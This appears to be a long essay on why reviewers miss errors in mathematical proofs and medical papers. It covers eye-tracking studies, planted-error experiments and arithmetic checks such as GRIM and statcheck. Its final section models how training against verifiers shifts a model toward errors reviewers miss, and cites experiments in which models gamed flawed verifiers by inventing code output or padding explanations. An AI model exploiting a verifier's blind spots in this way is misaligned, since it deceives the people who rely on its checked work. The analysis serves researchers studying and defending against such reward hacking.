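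The disagreement also appears in a larger sample. Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 mathematicians to judge one argument from undergraduate calculus. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who accepted it usually did not change their minds when they saw an objection that other mathematicians had raised. If they had simply overlooked a problem, we would expect more of them to give way, so they probably had different standards for what an author may leave out. (Some may just have been reluctant to back down.)

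The mathematicians in the 2012 study moved their eyes between lines about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for the students, and the extra movements were mostly between neighbouring lines. In the argument about primes, the mathematicians went back and forth most where a line needed a justification. They seem to have been checking whether each line followed from the one before. This is a good way to find a false claim, but it could easily miss an error like Kempe's, which no single step contains.

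### The dispute over skimming

A referee who surveys the whole argument first can more easily notice conflicts between distant parts. Mathematicians often report reading this way. Seven of Weber's eight participants checked the type of argument before the individual steps, and several said they read a proof for the general idea and then went back for the details.

Inglis and Alcock found no sign at Loughborough that mathematicians scan a proof before reading it. On average, the mathematicians had spent half of their reading time before they first looked at the last line. One participant said afterwards that she usually scans a proof first, but her eye movements did not match her account.

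Keith Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos reanalysed the same recordings proof by proof and concluded that skimming was common. Inglis and Alcock (2013), in *Skimming*, replied that this analysis had counted stray glances. One reader's eyes touched the last line of a proof after 0.6% of the reading time but did not return to it until 51% of the time had passed. Inglis and Alcock argued that nobody had finished a first read-through of that proof in much less than 30% of the time.

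Mathematicians may skim less than they believe. Mejía-Ramos and Weber (2014), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, surveyed 118 mathematicians at top American departments, and 92% agreed that they often skim a proof in a respected journal before reading it line by line. Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, had ten mathematicians each read a paper of 4 to 53 pages from their own field. They counted a reader as skimming if he or she reached the last third of the paper within the first third of the reading time, and none of the ten did. If half of all mathematicians skimmed in this sense, the chance of finding none in a sample of ten would be about 1 in 1,000.

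The ten readers were preparing to write a summary, so referees might behave differently. But Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, found negligible differences between the eye movements of people reading to understand a proof and people reading to check it. Skimming a proof before reading it closely therefore seems much rarer than mathematicians think, though the samples are small.

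Inglis and Alcock suggest another explanation. Mathematicians may use "skimming" to mean something slower than other people do. Perhaps the whole session, which lasted up to an hour, was the skim, and any line-by-line reading would come later.

Referees may describe their own habits inaccurately, which weakens the interview evidence. The evidence that they skip details is firmer, because some referees admitted it to the editor in reports that Greiffenhagen collected.

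### Gaps that an expert could fill

Referees can skip steps for the same reason that authors can omit them: an expert could supply what is missing. The philosopher Don Fallis distinguished several kinds of gap, which Frans and Kosolosky (2014), in *Mathematical Proofs in Practice*, summarize:

- An inferential gap, where the argument that the author has in mind does not work.
- An enthymematic gap, where the author has worked out the steps but leaves them out of the text.
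- An untraversed gap, where the author has not directly checked that the steps follow. It is universally untraversed if nobody else has checked either.

Fallis argues that mathematicians sometimes accept proofs with "universally untraversed" gaps, meaning steps that no mathematician has worked through, though he concedes that undeniable examples are hard to find. The quasithin case of the classification of finite simple groups, which specialists wrongly assumed Mason had settled, comes close to being one.

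Line Edslev Andersen, another philosopher, interviewed seven mathematicians about refereeing. According to Greiffenhagen, Andersen found that they compare a result with what they already know and check in detail only what looks surprising or suspicious. In practice, then, referees accept a gap if the missing step looks plausible, and they may never try to write it out.

An omission that nobody could fill can look exactly like a harmless one. The five-line argument is, in effect, that n × n = 3x, so n is divisible by 3. The missing reason is that if a prime number divides a product, it must divide one of the factors. If we change 3 to 4, the argument becomes that n × n = 4x, so n is divisible by 4. This reads just as well, but nobody can fill the gap because the conclusion can be false. For example, 2 × 2 = 4, but 2 is not divisible by 4.

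Here a reader can find the problem by trying n = 2. In research the test is often much harder. For 11 years, readers mistook Lebesgue's one-line remark about projections for an ordinary omission.

Readers try harder to fill a gap in a proof when they trust its author. Four of Weber's eight participants said they were more inclined to assume a dubious step was wrong if a student had written it, and would work harder to justify it if a colleague had. This is often reasonable, but a reader who finds a justification may have repaired the proof without noticing that the author's own reasoning was wrong.

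Experts can also disagree about whether a gap exists. In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki posted a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a major problem in number theory. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix argued that the text is not a proof, but the journal where Mochizuki is chief editor published it in 2021. When Greiffenhagen wrote about the case, some mathematicians accepted the proof, others thought it was flawed, and many were undecided.

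### The case for refereeing this way

Defenders of current practice can say that a referee's job is to judge whether a paper is interesting and probably right, and that certainty comes later. All eight mathematicians in Weber's study wanted more from a proof than correctness, usually insight, and one admitted to skipping the proofs in research papers if the results seemed convincing.

Important results also get further checks as people use them. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of seven famous problems, allows time for these checks by requiring a solution to have been in print for two years and to have won general acceptance before it awards the prize.

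Finally, many errors are repairable. After *Inventiones Mathematicae* had accepted his paper, one of Greiffenhagen's interviewees found a serious mistake that the referee had missed, and withdrew the paper. Two years later, someone else proved the result. In Bergman's reviews, too, most of the papers in which he found a serious error did not have a wrong result.

This is a good defence of the most important theorems, but critics doubt that it applies to the rest of the literature. Frans and Kosolosky quote the mathematician Melvyn Nathanson, who suspects that most papers in refereed journals get no real refereeing. He often finds mistakes in published papers, and thinks it is irrelevant whether he can fix them. That goes too far, because the theorem still holds if the error can be repaired. But a reader who has not tried to repair it does not know whether it can be. People mostly repair the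 results they need, so the known repairs may make errors in neglected papers look more harmless than they are.

Referees are unable to check some proofs, even important ones. Bordg (2021), in *A Replication Crisis in Mathematics?*, says peer review broke down over Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. Hales then used a proof assistant, a program like Lean, to check it.

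The defence is weakest for results that people cite without examining. A paper can have many citations and few careful readers, so its mistakes can matter even if, as some colleagues of Greiffenhagen's editors think, mistakes in papers nobody reads do no harm. Weber and Mejía-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, found that one of the three main ways mathematicians deal with a published proof is to rely on others who have read it. Later readers assume that the referee checked the details, which the referee may have left to them.

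## Planted and natural errors in medical papers

Since the 1990s, editors of medical journals have sent papers with planted errors to hundreds of reviewers and counted how many of the errors the reviewers reported. These studies come closer to giving a miss rate for each kind of error than the studies of mathematicians reading short proofs, which cover too few errors.

Many of these papers describe randomized trials, in which researchers assign patients to treatments by chance, so that the groups are otherwise alike, and compare the results. If doctors can steer healthier patients into one group, that group will do better even if its treatment is useless.

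### The BMJ's three test papers

The largest experiment took place at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Schroter, Black and colleagues (*Effects of training on quality of peer review*, 2004) took three published trial reports, removed the authors' names and put 14 errors into each, nine major and five minor. They sent the papers to reviewers several months apart and told them that the papers were part of a study.

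*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a second report, gives the detailed counts. The 607 reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so they missed 71%, 70% and 67% of them.

Some errors were much easier to find than others. In all three papers, reviewers reported biased randomization most often, and over 60% of those who recommended rejection mentioned it. Schroter and colleagues warn editors especially about errors in a study's context, such as a weak case for doing the study. A small preliminary study of 12 *BMJ* articles, presented at the Peer Review Congress, similarly found that the journal's review process dealt well with errors in the studies themselves but was much worse at catching errors in the medical assumptions behind them.

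These differences matter to an editor deciding how many reviewers to ask. If each reviewer has a 60% chance of noticing an error, three working independently will all miss it 6% of the time. If the chance is 10%, all three will miss it 73% of the time. Adding similar reviewers therefore helps least with the errors that reviewers most often miss.

The reviewers also differed from one another, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.9 errors for the first paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. If all the reviewers had been equally good and had found each error independently of the others, it would have been at most about 1.4. Some reviewers must have been considerably better at finding errors than others, or more thorough in reporting them.

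Training made little difference. Before the second paper, one group of reviewers attended a one-day workshop, another took a self-taught course and a third had no training. The workshop group found an average of 2.96 major errors, the self-taught group 3.14 and the untrained group 2.13, so even the best group missed about two thirds. On the third paper, the untrained reviewers found 2.71, and the other two groups' advantage was no longer statistically significant. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, later examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

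The test was artificial in ways that could have raised or lowered the scores. The *BMJ* would not normally send out papers this bad for review, and it did not pay the reviewers. Some reviewers discovered that the papers came from published articles. A few then assumed the work must be good, while others guessed that someone had tampered with it and looked harder.

### Other journals, and famous authors

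Fiona Godlee, who also worked on the trial just described, had published a similar experiment with two colleagues in 1998. They sent *BMJ* reviewers one paper with eight errors. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Neither hiding the authors' identities nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed this number significantly.

In the same year, William Baxt and colleagues reported on 203 reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* who had read an invented paper with 10 major and 13 minor errors. The reviewers found about a third of the major errors. Sixty-eight per cent failed to notice that the paper's results did not support its conclusions, the closest equivalent in a medical paper to a proof whose last step does not follow.

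A later experiment tested whether reviewers favor papers by famous authors. HealthDay (2016) reports that Kanu Okike and colleagues wrote a fake orthopaedics paper with five subtle errors and attributed it to two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. They randomly chose which reviewers saw the names, and 119 reviewers completed a review. Of those who saw the names, 87% recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of the others. Reviewers who saw the names also rated the paper's methods more highly, but the two groups did not differ in how many errors they detected.

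This complicates Voevodsky's explanation of why errors survive. If reviewers had read less carefully because they trusted the authors, those who saw the names should have found fewer errors. Seeing the names seems to have made reviewers more favourable to the paper without making them read it less carefully. The evidence is limited, because if hardly any reviewers noticed the subtle errors, the study was unlikely to show a difference between the groups.

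Authors' names can also count against a paper. In Godlee's experiment, reviewers who did not know the authors' names had about half the odds of recommending rejection as those who did, though the result was uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect.

### Did the reviewers stop listing errors?

All these counts measure what reviewers wrote down, and a reviewer who has already found a fatal flaw has little reason to keep looking for others. Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, used Godlee's experiment to argue that peer review does not work, and one of its reviewers, Trisha Greenhalgh, now a professor at Oxford, responded with this objection. In the letters by Greenhalgh and Wells to *Times Higher Education*, she recalls telling the journal that the paper had several fatal flaws, listing three, and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted, which they never asked her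 to do. In her view, the *BMJ* was treating review as a technical task of spotting errors, when it is a matter of judgement.

Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some of their reviewers may have stopped listing errors once they had enough to reject a paper. This explanation applies mainly to reviewers who recommended rejection. Reviewers who thought a paper publishable had good reason to list what needed fixing, so if stopping early were the main cause of the low counts, we would expect those reviewers to have reported more errors.

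Reviewers who recommended rejection reported more errors than those who did not. Schroter and colleagues found that, for each paper, fewer than 40% of the reviewers who did not recommend rejection mentioned the biased randomization. In Baxt's study, reviewers who recommended rejection reported 39% of the major errors, those who asked for revisions reported 30%, and those who recommended acceptance reported 17%.

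The comparison cannot tell us how many errors the rejecting reviewers noticed and left out. Suppose that all of them had silently noticed the biased randomization. At least 30% of the reviewers of the first *BMJ* paper did not recommend rejection, and over 60% of those did not mention it. So at least 18% of all the reviewers apparently missed the most visible error in the paper, and the share for harder errors must be larger. (Some may have noticed it and thought it unimportant, which would be a different failure.)

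Greenhalgh is therefore probably right that the averages understate what reviewers notice. But her objection matters less for predicting which errors end up in print, because papers get published when reviewers are willing to accept them, and the reviewers who were willing reported the fewest errors.

A checklist keeps reviewers from stopping early because they have to answer every item. According to *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature*, reviewers identified only about a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomized trials. In a later comparison, the usual reviewers caught 19% of the inadequately reported items, while early-career researchers using a structured checklist caught 84%. However, the checklist users also objected to 37% of the adequately reported items, compared with 20% for the usual reviewers. Still, reviewers seem able to find much of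 what they miss if someone asks them about it.

### A heart study with 39 contradictions

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones authors make. *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues, 2015) instead used natural errors from the published report of STAR-heart, a study of stem-cell treatment in which 191 patients with chronic heart failure received the cells and 200 did not. The report had passed peer review. After critics complained, the journal had the report's statistics reviewed again and let the report stand.

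The report contained 39 discrepancies, meaning sets of two or more statements that cannot all be true. For example, it said that 18.1% of the 200 untreated patients had a certain blockage, but 36 patients would be 18.0% and 37 would be 18.5%. It gave the change in a measure of oxygen use as −29.3, although the average had gone from 1,546 to 1,539, a change of −7. It also appeared to record patients as attending check-ups after they had died or dropped out.

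Cole and colleagues asked 260 people in seven countries to search the tables and figures for discrepancies. Together, the readers made 474 of a possible 10,140 detections, so they missed 95.3%. Sixty-two per cent of them found none, while the best reader found 26. The scoring was generous, since a reader who pointed out several examples of one type of discrepancy in a table got credit for every discrepancy of that type in the table.

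Although the readers were asked to list discrepancies, many read the results for their conclusions, as they would with any paper. Only 30% said afterwards that they had looked for discrepancies in both of the main tables. Half of the readers were medical students, and the median time spent was 20 minutes. The figure of 95% is therefore too high for a diligent expert, but even readers who had published research and spent at least the median time found only 11.5% of the discrepancies.

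The table below ranks the faults that have separate figures in these experiments. The ranking is only a rough guide because the experiments used different texts and readers.

| Fault | Who was reading | Share who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Biased randomization | *BMJ* reviewers who recommended rejection | over 60% |
| Biased randomization | *BMJ* reviewers who did not | under 40% |
| Inadequate account of how the random order was produced | Usual journal reviewers | 34% |
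| Conclusions that the results do not support | Baxt's reviewers | 32% |
| Inadequate account of the outcomes measured | Usual journal reviewers | 28% |
| Treated and untreated patients whose hearts differed at the start | Cole and colleagues' readers | 18% |
| Average of all 39 discrepancies in STAR-heart | Cole and colleagues' readers | 4.7% |
| A patient with an impossible grade of −24.8 for heart failure | Cole and colleagues' readers | 0% |

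Reviewers learn to look for the faults near the top, because every trial needs a fair way of assigning patients. Readers can mostly find the faults near the bottom only by doing a calculation or comparing two numbers that the text reports separately. Similarly, a referee of Kempe's proof could find the error only by carrying out one swap before checking the other.

With enough readers, someone may still notice a discrepancy that most miss. The 260 people found two that Cole and colleagues had missed in their own long analysis. If each reader had an independent 4.7% chance of finding a given discrepancy, about 50 readers would find it nine times out of ten. But none of the 260 noticed the impossible heart-failure grade, even though the scale runs from 1 to 4.

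A discrepancy doesn't always mean that a result is wrong. If one patient's record was missing, 36 patients out of 199 would be 18.1%, and the only mistake would be a missing footnote. But discrepancies are a warning sign. In *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, three scientists searched 100 reports for discrepancies without knowing which ones journals had retracted. They found a median of four in the retracted reports and a median of zero in the others. One trial reported that patients spent a median of 13 days in intensive care, but that the shortest stay was 14 days.

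Journals correct some natural errors. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial* reports published corrections to 24 of 127 trial articles. The corrections covered 38 errors, six of them serious enough to affect a study's conclusions. The counts are a minimum, because they include only errors that somebody noticed and a journal agreed to correct.

### Faults that lie outside the text

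Even a careful reader cannot detect some faults from the paper alone. For example, the numbers in STAR-heart also appeared in another publication, which attributed them to a randomized trial of 578 patients.

Mistakes in data and code are similar. If a programmer accidentally swaps the codes for the drug and the placebo, every table will be consistent but the conclusion will be backwards. *(Errors in statistical tests)3* points out that reviewers seldom have the data or software needed to check the most important parts of an analysis, and realistically would not have time to check them anyway.

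In 2006 a team at Duke University reported that the activity of a tumour's genes could predict which chemotherapy drugs would work. Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, tried to reproduce the results from the underlying data. They found gene lists shifted by one row and, for some drugs, labels that mixed up sensitive and resistant tumours. By then Duke had started clinical trials based on the predictions. The journal retracted the paper in 2011.

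Reviewers can see a paper's images but can easily overlook a repeated one, especially if someone has rotated or cropped it. Elisabeth Bik and two colleagues examined more than 20,000 published biomedical papers by eye and reported in 2016 that about 4% contained inappropriately duplicated images.

### Checking whether the numbers are possible

A mechanical test can find errors in reported numbers by doing the arithmetic that readers skip. In 2016, Nick Brown and James Heathers introduced one called GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means), which uses the fact that an average of whole numbers can take only certain values.

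Suppose a paper says that 20 people rated their pain in whole numbers from 1 to 7, and that the average was 3.48. That average is impossible, because the ratings would have to add up to 20 × 3.48 = 69.6, and whole numbers always add up to a whole number. The nearest possible averages are 3.45, from a total of 69, and 3.50, from a total of 70.

The test does not show what went wrong. Perhaps 25 people answered, since 87 ÷ 25 = 3.48, and the author gave the wrong number of people. Or perhaps each person answered five questions and the author averaged all 100 answers, which gives 3.48 if they total 348. Someone has to ask the author or look at the data to find out.

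GRIM is most useful for small groups. With 20 answers, only one in five two-decimal averages is possible, so a random misprint has about an 80% chance of failing the test. With 100 answers or more, every two-decimal average is possible and the test catches nothing. Brown and Heathers looked at 260 psychology papers and could apply GRIM to 71, about half of which contained at least one impossible average.

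Another program, statcheck, checks P values. A P value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Authors usually print it next to the test statistic they calculated it from, so a program can redo the calculation. Michèle Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on more than 250,000 P values from eight psychology journals. In 2016 they reported that half of the papers had at least one that did not match its statistic, and that in one paper in eight the mismatch might have changed whether a result counted as significant. Statcheck can read only results printed in psychology's standard format, so it is less useful for medical papers.

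People can make the same check by hand. Of 63 results in the *BMJ* from 2001, seven had a P value that did not match the test statistic. In one paper, the statistic was 1.7 and the P value was 0.30, but a statistic of 1.7 corresponds to a P value of 0.19. The P value was right, and the statistic was a misprint for 1.07. *(Errors in statistical tests)3* describes this slip as not very troubling, because nothing else in the analysis depends on it. The same misprint in an estimate of risk could do much more harm, since it would turn a 7% increase (1.07) into a 70% increase (1.70), and other researchers might use the number in later work.

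A third test applies to whole trials. If researchers assigned patients to groups at random, the groups should differ slightly at the start in traits such as age and weight, by amounts that statisticians can predict. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist, searched 5,087 trials for groups that were too similar or too different. Akst reports in *More Than 1 Percent of Clinical Trial Reports Appear Flawed* that Carlisle found about 80 trials that raised concern and thought more than half of those very probably contained errors in key data.

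Numbers can pass all three tests and still be false, because the tests detect only figures that contradict each other or are unlikely to arise by chance. Carlisle later screened 526 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*. He judged that false data appeared in 2% of the trials for which he had only the manuscript, and in 44% of those for which he also had the spreadsheet of each patient's results. Part of this gap arose because the journal at first requested spreadsheets mainly when it was already suspicious. But many of the signs he relied on, such as blocks of figures copied from one patient to another, are visible only in the spreadsheet.

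## The kinds of error that survive, and what they predict about a deceptive arguer

Careful reading could have exposed Kempe's mistake, but not the false data that Carlisle found only by checking the spreadsheets. Reviewers miss errors for different reasons, and a model trained against reviewers could come to rely on any of these reasons. So it is useful to sort errors by why reviewers miss them rather than by what the author did wrong.

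### Seven kinds of surviving error

| Kind, with an example | Telltale sign | Why it passes | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted possibility (Kempe's double swap) | A list of cases with no argument that it is complete, or two steps that the author checks only separately | Every case on the page is right, and nothing there points to the missing one | Prove that the cases cover everything, and carry out the steps in order on small examples |
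| Unsupported lemma (Roby's misquoted theorem) | An important step that rests on a name, a citation or "it is well known" | The reader recognizes the result and trusts its author | Compare the lemma and its conditions with the source, and search for a counterexample |
| Hidden assumption (Lebesgue's projections) | "There is" with no mention of what the thing depends on, or a theorem used without its conditions | The sentence looks complete, and the assumption holds in familiar examples | Write the shorthand out in full, and test extreme cases |
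| Slip in a long calculation (a misprinted P value) | Pages of formulas with no intermediate check, or two values for one quantity | Redoing the calculation is slow, so readers look at the result | Recalculate by another route or by computer |
| Proved statement that differs from the claimed one (theHigherGeometer's misdescribed definition) | Different wording in the abstract, the theorem and the last line of the proof | Every step of the proof may be valid | Do a statement check, including the definitions |
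| Faulty design or reporting (biased randomization) | Groups that differ at the start, or no account of how the researchers formed them | Reviewers have to notice what is absent, and may stop after one serious flaw | Answer every item on a checklist |
| Fault outside the text (Duke's shifted gene lists) | Often none, though authors may withhold data or code | The paper agrees with itself | Obtain the data and code and repeat the analysis |

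Some errors, such as the flaw in the OCB2 proof, fit more than one row. The most useful label for a checker is the one whose check would have exposed the error soonest.

Gaps have no row in the table because nearly every proof has them. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) quotes Andersen's conclusion that the gaps no mathematician has checked are "while not necessarily few, quite innocent". A gap is dangerous when it hides one of the errors in the table. An example from the grading rules in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) is writing "by symmetry" or "similarly" without showing that the two situations are alike, which is a common way to omit a possibility.

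Richard Brent also uses seven classes in *Some instructive mathematical errors*, but he sorts errors by what the author did. He separates using a false published result from misapplying a true one. Both count as unsupported lemmas here, because a reader finds both by opening the source. He also treats a sound proof of the wrong statement as a type of gap, but a reader who checked such a proof step by step would find nothing missing.

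Brent's examples show that a numerical check can expose a false formula or miss the error. A refereed journal published a false formula about prime numbers, and another author relied on it in a claimed proof of a generalized Riemann hypothesis. Brent refuted the formula by calculating both sides at a single point, which gave 1.2159 and 1.2230. He had also tested one of his own formulas by computer before publishing it in 1976, and the two sides agreed to about eight decimal places, the limit of the machine's precision. But the formula was wrong by less than 10⁻¹¹, and the error stood for 21 years. He had assumed that a function had a certain form, and the test was not precise enough to show that it didn't.

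A hidden assumption can occur even in a short, simple text. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) points out that Euclid, in the first proof of the *Elements*, assumed that two circles must meet if each passes through the other's centre. Anyone who draws the diagram sees them meet, and so has little reason to ask for a proof.

A statement check may involve more than two statements. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes the proposition checked in Lean, the theorem in the manuscript, and the achievement claimed in the announcement. A reader who confirms that the first two agree still has to compare the theorem with the announcement.

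The last two kinds matter most outside mathematics. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collects 91 errors that authors had acknowledged in 83 papers. Of these, 37 were in equations or proofs, 27 were duplicated or manipulated images, 18 were inconsistent numbers, and the other nine concerned statistics, materials or experimental set-up. The researchers removed many duplicated images to keep them from dominating the collection, so these counts don't reflect how common each kind is. They also excluded every error that a reader could find only with outside data or code, which leaves out the seventh kind almost by definition.

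### How training changes the mix

A list of surviving errors is a biased guide to what a trained model would do. Suppose a share pᵢ of honest authors' errors are of kind i, and reviewers miss this kind at rate mᵢ. The number of errors of kind i left in print is then proportional to pᵢ × mᵢ. A kind can be common in print because authors often make it or because reviewers often miss it, and we can't tell which from the list alone.

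This difference matters a great deal when a model is trained against a verifier. Suppose the model gets a reward of 1 when the verifier accepts an argument and 0 otherwise. A wrong argument of kind i then earns an average reward of mᵢ, the probability that the verifier accepts it. Developers often subtract a penalty when the model departs from the behavior it started with. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains that without this penalty, the best strategy is to produce only the few outputs with the highest reward.

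Let qᵢ be the share of kind i among the trained model's errors. Leaving correct arguments aside for the moment, training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

Σ qᵢmᵢ − τ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

Σ sums over all the kinds. The first sum is the average reward. The second, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the model keeps its old mix and grows as the new mix moves away from it. The temperature τ (tau) sets the strength of the penalty. At a low temperature, the model can change its mix a lot for a small gain in reward.

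At the best mix, moving a little weight from one kind to another cannot raise the total. Every kind must therefore have the same marginal value, mᵢ − τ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) − τ. Solving for qᵢ gives

qᵢ ∝ pᵢ × exp(mᵢ/τ)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and exp(x) is eˣ. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the same derivation for individual texts. The formula is much older than language models. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, control theorists derived it again in the 2000s, and researchers training language models largely rediscovered it.

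The miss rate is now in an exponent, while the honest share is still only a multiplier. An invented example with three kinds of error and a temperature of 0.1 shows how much this matters. It assumes the model starts with the habits of the human authors it learned from.

| Kind | Honest share p | Miss rate m | Share of honest errors that survive review | p × exp(m/0.1) | Share of the trained model's errors |
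|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 0.6 | 0.2 | 37.5% | 4.4 | 1.4% |
| Omitted cases | 0.3 | 0.4 | 37.5% | 16.4 | 5.1% |
| Unsupported lemmas | 0.1 | 0.8 | 25% | 298.1 | 93.5% |

After training, unsupported lemmas make up about 93% of the errors the model writes and 97% of those the verifier accepts, but someone who studied only the surviving errors would rank them last.

The result depends heavily on the temperature. At τ = 0.25, unsupported lemmas would make up 47% of the model's errors, and at τ = 1 only 16%. Some developers drop the penalty, and then nothing in the objective keeps the model close to its earlier behavior. Repeated filtering without a penalty, as in the earlier example where a model copies whatever the verifier accepted, has much the same effect. With the numbers in this table, five rounds of filtering would bring unsupported lemmas to 91% of the errors the model writes.

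Correct arguments get the largest factor, exp(10), if the verifier always accepts them. As in the earlier example, errors therefore outnumber correct arguments after training only on problems the model rarely solved beforehand. If one attempt in ten is correct before training, 88% are correct afterwards, but if only one in 1,000 is, 6% are correct afterwards.

The formula also assumes that a miss rate of 80% means any unsupported lemma has an 80% chance of getting past whichever reviewer reads it. But a computer program may always give the same verdict on a given lemma, so that it accepts 80% of unsupported lemmas every time and always rejects the rest. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that with fixed verdicts and a low temperature, the ideal result is the starting model with its rejected outputs removed. The mix of errors would then be close to 37.5, 37.5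 and 25%, as in the human record.

To reach that result, the model would have to learn exactly which arguments pass. If it can control only which kind of error it makes, and not whether a particular example passes, each kind still passes with probability mᵢ and the original formula applies. Real models presumably fall somewhere in between. Dymetman argues that in practice, lowering the temperature tends to drive a model towards a small number of accepted outputs rather than the filtered mix. The direction of the shift is therefore more believable than the 93% figure.

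### Three predictions

The first prediction is that models trained against human reviewers will rely on the kinds of error that reviewers already miss in human work. We should expect unsupported lemmas, hidden assumptions and omitted possibilities in their proofs, and inconsistent numbers in tables that are far apart in their scientific papers. We should expect little biased randomization, because reviewers are relatively good at noticing it.

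However, errors that reviewers usually catch should become rare, even if authors often make them, and errors that reviewers seldom catch should become common, even if few authors make them. Perfect algebra and a lack of misprints would then be little evidence that an argument's cited lemmas are true. In human authors, carelessness in small things may be a useful warning of carelessness in large ones, but training could remove the small errors and leave the serious ones.

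Finally, some accepted errors should be of kinds that honest authors almost never make. Suppose one such kind makes up one in 1,000 of the model's errors at the start, and reviewers never catch it. In the invented example, its share would rise to 6% at τ = 0.1 and to 35% at τ = 0.05. Honest authors normally believe that the theorems they cite exist. People who check machine-written work should be prepared for citations made without that belief, and for definitions that change from one part of a long text to another.

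This last prediction is the least certain. The formula describes where training would end if it worked perfectly, but a model cannot learn from an error it never makes during training.

### If a model lacks the intuitions that authors and reviewers share

All three predictions use miss rates from reviewers reading human errors. These rates may not carry over to models, because a model may lack the sense of what is plausible that authors and referees share.

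A model's errors could be easier to catch than a human author's, because a model might assert something that no mathematician would believe, and the referee would notice. They could also be harder to catch, because a referee who goes straight to the part a human would have found difficult could miss a model's mistake in a routine part.

Changing one miss rate can overturn the prediction. If reviewers missed only 30% of unsupported lemmas instead of 80%, 72% of the trained model's errors in the example would be omitted cases and only 9% would be unsupported lemmas. The starting shares may also differ from those in the example. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which lists failures in machine-written proofs, found that hidden assumptions were common and faulty divisions into cases were comparatively rare.

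Experiments so far suggest that errors by stronger models are harder to spot. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models solved problems and judged each other's solutions, and they rejected fewer of the wrong solutions when a stronger model had written them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports one case in which the share of wrong answers a verifier caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models producing the answers became stronger.

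Whether an error survives also depends on who checks it. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had produced them. They were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how persuasive each model's errors were. A model checking its own answers is like a referee with the same blind spots as the author. A human referee, who does not share the model's training, might do better than a second copy of the model.

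The verifiers in these experiments were all models, so the results are only indirect evidence about people. The results do support a practical point made in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), that experimenters have to test a verifier on a model's own errors to find out how often it will miss them. A verifier can be excellent at finding planted errors and still be poor at finding the ones a particular prover tends to make.

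### Which results would count for and against

A few small experiments have tested the selection argument, though not on proofs. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals, using a deliberately flawed verifier to mark the answers. In some runs the verifier accepted any output that contained a certain word, and the models learned to use it. With one such word, they mostly kept calculating correctly but stopped improving. When the word was associated with computer code, they began writing code and inventing its output. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy then ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier.

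The verifier's overall error rate did not predict these outcomes. In another test, the verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one on either side. When Egashira and colleagues narrowed the flaw to answers on only one side, the verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but the training result was worse. This supports the claim that which errors a verifier misses matters more than how many it misses.

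Other results count against the simple formula. Egashira and colleagues found that a rewarded habit could fade if it was rare at the start and tended to accompany wrong answers. The formula has no term for how well a habit fits with solving the problem. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers built eight biases into AI judges, and the models in training never exploited two of them. A model therefore won't necessarily exploit a weak point in a verifier.

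Gupta and Joshi also conclude that models can learn to trigger a verifier's systematic mistakes but not its random ones. This agrees with the formula, because if reviewers missed every kind of error equally often, exp(mᵢ/τ) would be the same for all kinds and training would not change the mix of errors.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) provides the best evidence that the weak points can be predicted. The researchers trained small models to explain why a computer system had allowed or blocked a request. Because the rules were known exactly, a program could calculate which facts had decided each case. The researchers then built several flawed verifiers and examined each one before training any model against it.

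One verifier checked that the facts cited in an explanation were enough to settle the decision, but did not check for irrelevant ones. Given two explanations of different quality, it ranked the worse one higher 21% of the time. The researchers predicted that models trained with this verifier would start citing too many facts, and the models did. In one late example, the model cited eight facts where three decided the case. The average score the verifier gave reached 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Models trained with a correct verifier improved to 0.87. Repeated runs with other models and settings produced the predicted type of failure, but the amount of damage varied. Checkers may likewise be able to use the selection argument to decide where to look, but not to predict how many errors they will find.

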